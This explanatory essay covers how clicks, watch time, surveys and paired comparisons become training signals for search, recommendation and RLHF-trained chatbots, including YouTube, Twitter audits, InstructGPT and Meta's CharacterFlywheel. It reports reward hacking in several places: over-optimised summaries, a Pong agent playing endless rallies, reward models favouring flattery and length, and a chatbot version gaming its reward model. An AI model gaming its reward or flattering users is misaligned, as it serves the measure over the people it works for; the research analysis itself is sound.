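Online shops use similar data. *Beyond Text* (2026) describes a product search system trained on 20 million query-product pairs from three months of search logs. Each product was represented by its title and picture. About 10% of the labels indicated strong interest, 30% weak interest and 60% none.

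Alibaba's newer work relies less visibly on clicks. In *Pailitao-VL*, Chen, Ju and colleagues (2026) list click logs among the usual training signals for such systems, but say the usual training fails to tell nearly identical products apart. They instead used an AI model to sort noisy product data into clusters, each meant to contain a single product. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) still uses behaviour for a different task. It suggests items that go with the one in a photograph, such as shoes for a dress, based on records of what people buy together.

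Airbnb divides the labelling differently when choosing cover pictures for its listings. According to *OptiCover* (2026), a commercial AI model can label what a picture shows, such as a watermark, a face or a type of room. Clicks serve as labels for a separate model that predicts which of two pictures more people will click.

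## When clicks and watch time became the goal

A classifier trained on click labels uses clicks only as evidence of what a picture shows. For Airbnb's cover-picture model, clicks are the goal.

Clicks can be good labels even when they are a bad goal for ranking. Suppose an image search engine has 1,000 pictures for "windmill". Of these, 990 show windmills, and people who see one of them click it 20% of the time. The other ten show spectacular sunsets with no windmill, and people click those 30% of the time. If the search engine shows all the pictures equally often, more than 98% of the clicks will be on windmills, so the clicks make excellent labels. But if it puts the pictures with the highest click rates first, the top ten will all be sunsets. Few people look much further, so from then on most of the recorded clicks for "windmill" will be on sunsets.

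This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Here it happened without anyone cheating, because sorting by clicks brought sunsets that were already in the collection to the top. If photographers notice and start uploading more sunsets with "windmill" in the caption, the results will get worse.

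### The exposure loop

Ranking by past clicks also affects which clicks the system can collect next:

1. A model trained on earlier responses chooses which items to show.
2. People click some of those items. They can't respond to the ones they don't see.
3. The company adds the new clicks to its data and retrains the model.
4. The retrained model chooses the next page.

Suppose two photographs of windmills, A and B, are equally good, and each gets a click from 20% of the people who see it. The page has room for only one. The search engine shows each photograph once, and by chance the person who sees A clicks and the person who sees B doesn't. About a third of the time, one photograph will get a click and the other won't. A now has a click rate of 100% and B has 0%, so the search engine shows A. After 1,000 more searches, A has about 201 clicks from 1,001 showings. Its rate has fallen to 20%,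 but B's is still zero, from a single showing. More searches won't correct this, because none of them will provide information about B.

The feedback loop is weaker if the page shows both photographs, because propensity weighting can then correct for how often people look at each one.

*DPR* (2023) calls the effect of such loops the "rich-get-richer" problem and points out that data from random recommendations doesn't have it. A search engine can therefore limit the loop by showing some items at random, which is called exploration. If it shows B in a random 10% of searches, B will get about 20 clicks from 100 showings, and the data will show that the two photographs do about equally well.

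Exploration loses clicks when B is worse. If only 5% of people click B, those 100 showings will bring 5 clicks instead of the 20 that A would have brought. A hundred showings also give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 20%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 12% to 28% by chance. Testing 10,000 new pictures even this roughly would take a million showings. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, describes algorithms that lose fewer clicks by weighting the random choice towards certain items, such as those that look promising but have had few showings.

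The loop may change people as well as the data. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) analyses a mathematical model in which recommendations shift users' interests, sometimes to extremes. In the model, perfectly accurate recommendations often sped this up, and the best remedies were continuous random exploration and a steadily growing supply of items. These results are theoretical. Testing them on real users would require a good measure of their interests, which can't be observed directly.

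Exploration does nothing about the sunsets. It would only confirm that people like to click them.

### YouTube changes its measure

YouTube had a similar problem. In September 2012 it explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a blog post for video creators, that it had designed its search results and suggestions to produce views. This rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even if viewers then abandoned them. YouTube gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example.

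Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building YouTube's recommendations, gave a more ordinary example in a 2021 post for the company, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks a promising video, but it shows a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next several videos they click are the same, and each click would have counted as a success under the old measure.

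YouTube therefore began to favour videos that increased the total time people spent watching, including time spent on later videos. The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012) reported that YouTube extended the change to search rankings in October. Goodrow wrote that views immediately fell by 20%, while the 2012 post reported an immediate rise in viewing time. Most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails also began to disappear, according to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow On Why Views Are A Bad Metric*. These are the company's own claims, but they are plausible, because a tennis fan who finds the match at the first attempt doesn't need to click four other videos.

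Watch time fixed this problem because it depends on what people do after they have seen some of the video.

Video makers soon began to target the new measure too. Some had already shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, and others had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that neither change would necessarily work.

Watch time also can't distinguish time people are glad they spent from time they regret. In 2012 YouTube took more viewing as a sign of happier viewers. By 2021 Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal", and recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to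 five stars, and only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". A model predicts how everyone else would have rated the video. YouTube now lists long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the system's two goals.

Satisfaction also has limits as a goal. Goodrow noted that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. So for news and information, YouTube also uses human evaluators' judgements of accuracy, which can override signals from viewers' behaviour and ratings.

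Even a company that cares only about use can misjudge a change if it measures the result too soon. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. It reports that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook did the opposite and removed some quality scores from its ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

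### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's engagement ranking from outside the company. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending two minutes on a tweet.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet's content, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order, so comparing the two sets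 helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers vary among the newest tweets. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
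| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. This happened even though the ranking chose political tweets that people said they wanted less. Overall, though, people slightly preferred the tweets it chose.

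Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on people's answers, by taking the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly 20 collected. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's choices, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

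The audit covered one moment, so it can't show whether the effects on readers lasted. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so it is weak evidence of what people would choose from everything on Twitter.

Different kinds of engagement may cause different parts of this gap. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. The researchers used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values that users said they held. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking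 promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a repeat of the study found a very small positive correlation for Republicans.

The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The correlation for replies was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with a post may therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues proposed this loop as an explanation for the mismatch but did not test it, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

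### How more use can leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can happen even if a company only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away.

In their model, a person has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. The deliberate side decides whether to visit the platform, but the impulsive side can keep her there. Four quantities determine what happens:

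- *v* is the average value of an item to her deliberate side.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her deliberate side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes her go on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While her deliberate side wants more, she views an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that she gains nothing from further items, but impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p) on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

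items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She can foresee the average result of a visit, so she stays away if the net benefit is negative. With v at 1.6, W at 1 and q at 0.8, changing only the moreishness gives:

| p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only use would choose a p of 0.75, where the user views the most items and gains nothing from her visit. If p is any higher, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises use always reduces the net benefit to zero.

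Better content can produce the same amount of use. If p is zero and q rises to 0.875, she again views eight items on average, but her net benefit is 4.8. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from the length of her visits.

In this model, adding some moreish items can increase both use and benefit if those items are also more valuable, but maximising use still reduces the benefit to zero.

The proof is about an idealised person, so it doesn't show how close any real platform is to that point. It also assumes that the deliberate side's judgement is the person's true interest. This is disputable, because someone may plan an evening of lectures and be right to enjoy the comedy instead.

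### The case for engagement

What people say they want is also an imperfect measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that answers can differ a lot between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" People also mostly give fours and fives on five-point scales, so one YouTube survey offered "not good" and then four grades from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can choose the wording that gets the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

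The best evidence that engagement contains real information comes from experiments that remove engagement ranking. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. Over the next three months, these users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Several platforms at the workshop had run longer experiments of this kind and found that people also came back less often, and that the effects lasted for months or years.

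Return visits are better evidence than time spent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user's deliberate side decides whether to visit, so a ranking that only exploited impulse should make people come back less. But habit can also bring people back, and the normal rankings in these experiments also used quality scores and other information, so their effect on return visits can't be attributed to engagement alone.

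Workshop participants generally found that actions requiring more effort or intent, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, were better indicators of whether people would keep using a platform. This fits Epstein and colleagues' finding on likes and reposts, though their finding on replies suggests that effort alone isn't enough.

### Combining surveys with behaviour

Surveys can reach a random sample of users, including those who rarely click anything, but few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), by Li, He and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a survey that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" It appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people respond, so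 it collects less than one answer per 10,000 views.

Clicks and watch times far outnumber these survey answers and would outweigh them in ordinary training, so Li and colleagues gave the survey data its own small set of adjustable numbers in the ranking model. They also adapted a training method from language models to push the main ranking towards videos that people called satisfying and away from those they didn't. They report that this consistently improved satisfaction measures in live tests.

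Li and colleagues checked the survey against behaviour and found that people engaged less than usual with videos they called unsatisfying and more than usual with videos they called satisfying. They took this as evidence that the survey was valid. It is also evidence that clicks and watch time are related to satisfaction.

Facebook now surveys randomly chosen viewers of its short videos, called Reels, about how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. Lakhani's *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (2026), an article on a marketing website, puts the precision of the earlier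 signals at 48.3% and that of the survey model at 63.2%.

Nearly all the survey answers in such a system are predictions. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation in those answers. Predictions this rough can still improve a ranking when a company combines them with other information, but a ranking that relied on them alone would tend to put the videos with the most overestimated ratings at the top.

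## Asking people to compare, from an image game to language models

A company can also show people several items and ask which is best. Microsoft did this for image search with an online game called Picture This, which Bennett, Chickering and Mityagin (2009) describe in *Learning Consensus Opinion*. Like the ESP Game, it paired strangers at random. Both players saw the same pictures and the same search phrase, such as "microphone", and each chose the picture that best matched the phrase.

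If the players picked the same picture, each earned one point for each picture shown, and the next round had one more picture, up to nine. If they disagreed, they earned nothing and the next round had one fewer, down to two. A game ended after two minutes or 100 points. Players could exchange their points for T-shirts, music, software and computer hardware.

Players of the ESP Game came up with the words themselves, whereas Microsoft took the phrases from its search logs, so the answers were about things people had searched for. The pictures were the top 50 results from Microsoft's own search engine, so any good picture outside those results was left out.

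### Shuffled pictures and test queries

Each player saw the pictures in a different random order. Some players may have favoured the top-left picture, but every picture was equally likely to be there, so over many rounds this gave no picture an advantage. Microsoft therefore didn't have to estimate how often people looked at each position, as propensity weighting requires, or show worse results to people who were really searching.

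The prizes gave people a reason to cheat, and there were discussion boards about how to do it. Shuffling the pictures defeated the simplest plan, in which two players agree to always pick the first one. Pairing players at random made it harder for cheaters to play together. Players could answer "no good image", but they earned no points for agreeing on it, because otherwise they could have scored by giving that answer every time.

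Two players who clicked at random would average only one point a round, because with k pictures they would agree in one round out of k and earn k points each. But two fast programs could earn a lot of points by playing many rounds. Microsoft therefore monitored the game for automated play and occasionally gave players a puzzle that is hard for programs to solve. It also mixed in test queries for which a person had checked that one picture was obviously best, and it flagged anyone who chose a different picture as a possible cheat.

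Over 34 days, players made about 5.2 million choices for 427 queries. A player who picks one picture out of four prefers it to the other three. Bennett and colleagues added a preference over an imaginary neutral picture, because the player could have answered "no good image" and didn't. The choices gave about 18 million pairwise preferences, which are not independent, since one careless click produces several wrong preferences.

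### From choices to scores

Bennett and colleagues compared three ways of turning players' choices into a ranking. The frequency model scores a picture by how often players picked it when they saw it. This underrates a picture that usually appeared beside other good ones, and the game was designed to show pictures of similar quality together in about two-thirds of rounds.

The pairwise model allows for the competition. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

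P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

If the scores are equal, each picture wins half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so A wins 1/1.37 of the time, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change how often each picture wins. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

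The Bradley-Terry model can also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the score gaps add up to 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. This is useful when data is scarce, but it assumes that people judge everything on a single scale. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on preference data, objects that preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and combine many qualities into one number. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

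The third model came from a program for predicting moves in the board game Go. It keeps an estimate of each picture's score and of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every choice.

To test the models, Bennett and colleagues trained them on players from one server and used them to predict the choices of different players on another. The table gives each model's errors as a fraction of the errors made by assuming that players would pick whatever Microsoft's search engine ranked highest.

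| Model | Trained only on choices where partners agreed | Trained on all choices |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.3713 | 0.3504 |
| Pairwise | 0.3451 | 0.3335 |
| Go | 0.3408 | 0.3325 |

All three models made just over a third as many errors as the search engine's ranking. The pairwise and Go models performed almost equally well and needed less data than the frequency model. Every model improved when it also learned from choices where partners had disagreed, so doubtful labels were worth keeping, as they were in Clickture.

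The test was fairly easy, however, because it counted only choices that both partners had agreed on. In rounds between two people, partners agreed about half the time, compared with the 28% expected from random clicking.

### A player's own view or a guess at her partner's

Bennett and colleagues argue that players will give their real opinion because it is a good way to agree with their partners. This is reasonable if a player has no idea what her partner thinks, since her own choice is then her best evidence of what a stranger would choose. But if the query is "jaguar" and she expects seven players in ten to pick the animal, she should pick it too, even if she prefers the car, because she would win 70% of the time instead of 30%.

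Waggoner and Chen (2014) proved a general version of this conclusion in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. Rewarding agreement draws out what players know in common, which may differ from what each of them believes. A player who can tell a windmill from a similar-looking water pump has no reason to use that knowledge unless she expects her partner to have it too. Weber and colleagues' program for the ESP Game is an extreme case, since it agreed with its partners on most images without access to the images.

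A guess at what most people want is still useful for ranking search results, but it is less useful for labelling, because if most players mistake a lighthouse for a windmill, the game rewards the mistake. Such guesses also hide the preferences of people who want something different from the majority.

As a partial check against expert judgement, Bennett and colleagues compared the pairwise model's ranking with grades from Microsoft's editors for 60 of the queries. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.67. On the usual definition, the two rankings had about 84% of pairs in the same order. The paper describes tau as the share of pairs in the right order, which would make it 67%. Either figure is well above the 50% expected if the players' ranking were random.

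### Learning a score from comparisons

Fitting the pairwise model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. If people chose A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best gap between their scores is ln(75/25), or about 1.1, because the formula then gives a 75% probability of choosing A.

With many items, a program has to find all the scores together. It multiplies the predicted probabilities of all the choices and looks for the scores that give the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. For a single comparison, this gives the loss

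loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ is the score of the chosen item and r₂ is the score of the rejected one. If the chosen item is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training raises r₁ and lowers r₂ in proportion to 1 − P, the probability that the model gave to the other outcome. That is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so choices the model didn't expect change it more.

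In Picture This, each score belonged to a particular picture, so a new picture had no score until people compared it with others. A reward model is a neural network that calculates the score from the item itself, so it can score items nobody has judged. The loss is the same, but training adjusts the network instead of a list of scores.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used reward models to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. This can take thousands of hours of play, far too much for a person to score. So the researchers had people compare pairs of one- or two-second clips, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and used its scores as the rewards.

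A comparison took three to five seconds on average. Robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing score, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour.

People sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of responses were random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The prediction then always stays between 5% and 95%, so one mistaken answer can't cause a huge change in the scores.

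The researchers also had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they did so only at the start, the reward model for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The program then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

### From clips to answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to requests of all kinds in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the resulting models InstructGPT. This use of the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

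Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they called labellers. The labellers first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to imitate them, using about 13,000 requests, or prompts. RLHF then had four steps:

1. *Sampling.* The model wrote several answers to the same prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.
2. *Comparison.* A labeller ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.
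3. *Reward model.* A second network learned to score answers from these pairs, using the loss above. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts. The researchers processed all the pairs from one prompt together, because treating them as separate examples made the network fit the training data too closely.
4. *Policy training.* The language model, called the policy, wrote new answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation made high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to judge these answers.

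In the last step, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happened to score highly. To discourage this, both teams subtracted a penalty from the score. For an answer y to a prompt x, the reward was

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning began. With β at 0.05, the value in the main summary experiments, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23 points.

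Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens when the model optimises the reward model's score more strongly. The summaries improved at first, but then people began to like them less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, summaries with higher scores were worse, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

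With moderate training, the method worked well. Labellers preferred summaries from a small model trained this way to the ones people had written on Reddit 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate those human summaries, the figure was 43%. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

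### How often labellers agreed

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and the separate group agreed on 77.3%. In the summary project, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73%.

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. But they don't mean that more than a quarter of the labels are wrong. Suppose one summary in each pair is better, and each person independently picks it 83% of the time. Two people would both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, with probability 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%. A majority of three labellers would be right about 92% of the time, and would agree with a researcher about 78% of the time.

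When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to that prediction. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to behave like random error, which extra labels can average out. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, because it preferred to have more comparisons. Removing the less confident labels or the labellers who agreed least didn't help the reward model, just as disagreements were worth keeping in Picture This. Extra labels would not correct a mistake that everyone shared, such as preferring a confident summary to an accurate one.

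Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learned the tastes of particular people. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to other labellers, though all the labellers were hired for the same project.

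### Where the method came from

Picture This and InstructGPT both used Bradley and Terry's model, but the model was decades older than either, so this overlap is not evidence that RLHF came from image search. Bennett and colleagues connect the model to work on human judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in the 1920s. Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry, chess ratings and earlier research on training robots from people's preferences. They don't cite Picture This or studies of image clicks.

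Reward modelling has a documented connection to web search. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach was developed in earlier work on learning to rank, and they cite Joachims's 2002 paper on preferences drawn from search clicks as one example of its use. But they drew on ranking research in general, and the researchers who developed RLHF could have reached the same formula through statistics or chess.

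### What developers have added since

RLHF no longer always includes a separate reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes methods that train the language model directly on preferences. The best known is direct preference optimisation. It replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss on these scores makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

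Models can also make the comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists AI feedback among the additions to RLHF, along with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a written set of principles. This makes comparisons cheaper, but the judging model may make errors of its own, and it will repeat them consistently. For some tasks a program can check the result instead, for example by running tests on a model's code, but this doesn't work for tasks like writing a condolence letter. Lambert considers preference data difficult to replace because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer.

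### A paid comparison and a click

A person who clicks on a picture typed the query herself and knows what she wanted. InstructGPT's labellers mostly saw prompts written by strangers and had to work out what those strangers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers may sometimes have guessed wrong. A labeller who reads "make this email friendlier" can't ask whether the email is going to a close colleague or an angry customer.

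A searcher may never notice the best thumbnail, but the labeller sees every answer and has to rank them all. Ranking an answer last is therefore a judgement about it, unlike not clicking on a thumbnail.

A labeller also answers a specific question written by the researchers, which a user who clicks does not. In the robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen", then explained what counted as better for each robot. One robot was supposed to move to the right as fast as possible, so contractors judging it were applying the researchers' criterion more than their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When later asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect that their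 instructions were partly responsible for this kind of hedging.

Someone who clicks on the wrong picture loses a few seconds, but if a labeller prefers an answer containing bad advice, any harm falls on the people who later rely on the model. The labeller may instead risk losing her job. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour, kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the lowest performers. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also gave labellers a reason to choose the summary they thought the researchers would prefer over the one they liked better.

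## How chat users' behaviour becomes training data

A chatbot's users know what they wanted from an answer, which InstructGPT's labellers often had to guess. Users' reactions are also cheap to collect, because people produce them in the course of using the chatbot.

A chat user normally sees only one answer, so she can't rank it against others, and she may leave without reacting. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and evidence that asking for ratings often can make people less satisfied. Developers therefore look for evidence in the behaviour of users who don't give ratings.

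### What a chat product can record

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The few users who rate answers | The answer was good | She may be saying thank you or goodbye |
| Thumbs-down | The few users who rate answers | The answer was wrong or unhelpful | She may dislike a correct answer |
| Asking for a new answer | Users who still hope for a better one | The first answer disappointed her | She may want a second idea to go with the first |
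| Copying | Users who need the text elsewhere | The answer was useful | People rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoy it |
| Editing the answer | Users working on a document or program | Her changes show what was wrong | She may have changed her mind about what she wanted |
| Complaining or correcting | Users who think another try is worthwhile | Her message names the fault | Her first request may have been unclear |
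| Thanking the chatbot | Polite users | The answer solved her problem | She may be thanking it for trying |
| Continuing the conversation | Users with time and a reason to stay | She enjoyed it | She may still not have what she came for |
| Accepting suggested code | Programmers | The code was what she needed | She may delete it a minute later |

The first two rows are explicit feedback and most of the others are implicit. Complaints fall in between, since a user who writes "that's the wrong year" is deliberately judging the answer but mainly wants a better one.

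No row covers the users who do nothing. Some of them were satisfied, some gave up, and the log looks the same for both.

### Three ways to train on the signals

- *Filtering examples.* The developer keeps the answers that users liked, or that a program predicts they would like, and trains the model to imitate them.
- *Fitting a reward model.* A program learns from the log to predict a reaction, such as a thumbs-up, to any answer. Its predictions can then choose examples for filtering, or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.
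- *Direct reinforcement learning.* The product shows an answer, records the reaction and uses that as the reward. This needs a lot of traffic, because a typical answer gets one reaction from one person.

The same error in the data can do more harm under one training method than another. Suppose 2% of the answers that users liked end with needless flattery. If a model imitates those answers, about 2% of its examples will contain flattery. But if a reward model scores flattering endings slightly higher, reinforcement learning can raise the chatbot's reward by adding one to every answer.

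### Meta's social chatbots

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on chat users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, which the team measured as *breadth* (how regularly people used the characters) and *depth* (how much they used them, counting only people who used them at all).

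The team started from Llama 3.1, one of Meta's general-purpose language models, and made 15 versions of a chatbot, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. For each version, they sampled recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, and had trained annotators compare possible answers. They then fitted reward models to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, trained the new version, and tested it on real users.

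They also trained classifiers on users' reactions. Each one read a conversation and an answer, then predicted whether a particular reaction would follow. The team tried five reactions:

- another message within ten minutes
- a "love" emoji
- a thumbs-up
- a thumbs-down
- written feedback on the answer

If the classifier assigns probability p to a reaction, its loss is −log p when the reaction occurs and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't. A satisfied user who never taps the thumbs-up therefore counts the same as a dissatisfied one.

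Nie and colleagues kept only the classifiers for continued conversation and thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently. In a small study, these two largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. But the team decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- *Late ratings.* Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. The classifier learned to prefer long answers to useful questions.
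- *Ratings at the end.* Users tended to give a thumbs-up as they were leaving, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. This favoured flattery.
- *Different topics.* The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between, for example, romantic role-play and making pictures. A classifier could do well by recognising the topic, without judging the answer.
- *Earlier messages.* The classifiers relied too much on how happy the user had seemed before the answer arrived.

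People rate the last answer in a conversation partly because of when it comes. This resembles position bias in search, but it is harder to measure because a chatbot can't easily move a goodbye to the middle of a conversation the way a search engine can reorder its results.

The team used the two classifiers for filtering instead. A model wrote several answers to a user's message, and the program ranked them mainly by the annotators' reward model but also by the classifiers' predictions. If the best answer scored above a threshold, it became an example for the next chatbot to imitate.

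On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On Meta's internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model on one kind of conversation, and they have since tried to keep such figures below 65%. As with OpenAI's summaries, the main reward model was trained on paid comparisons, not on users' reactions.

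### What Meta measured

Each live test lasted seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

These gains reflect the combined effect of many changes between versions. Letting the characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7%. In another test, a chatbot trained on messages people had sent to the latest version scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth than one trained on messages sent to older versions. No reported test compares training with and without the user-reaction classifiers, so their contribution is unknown.

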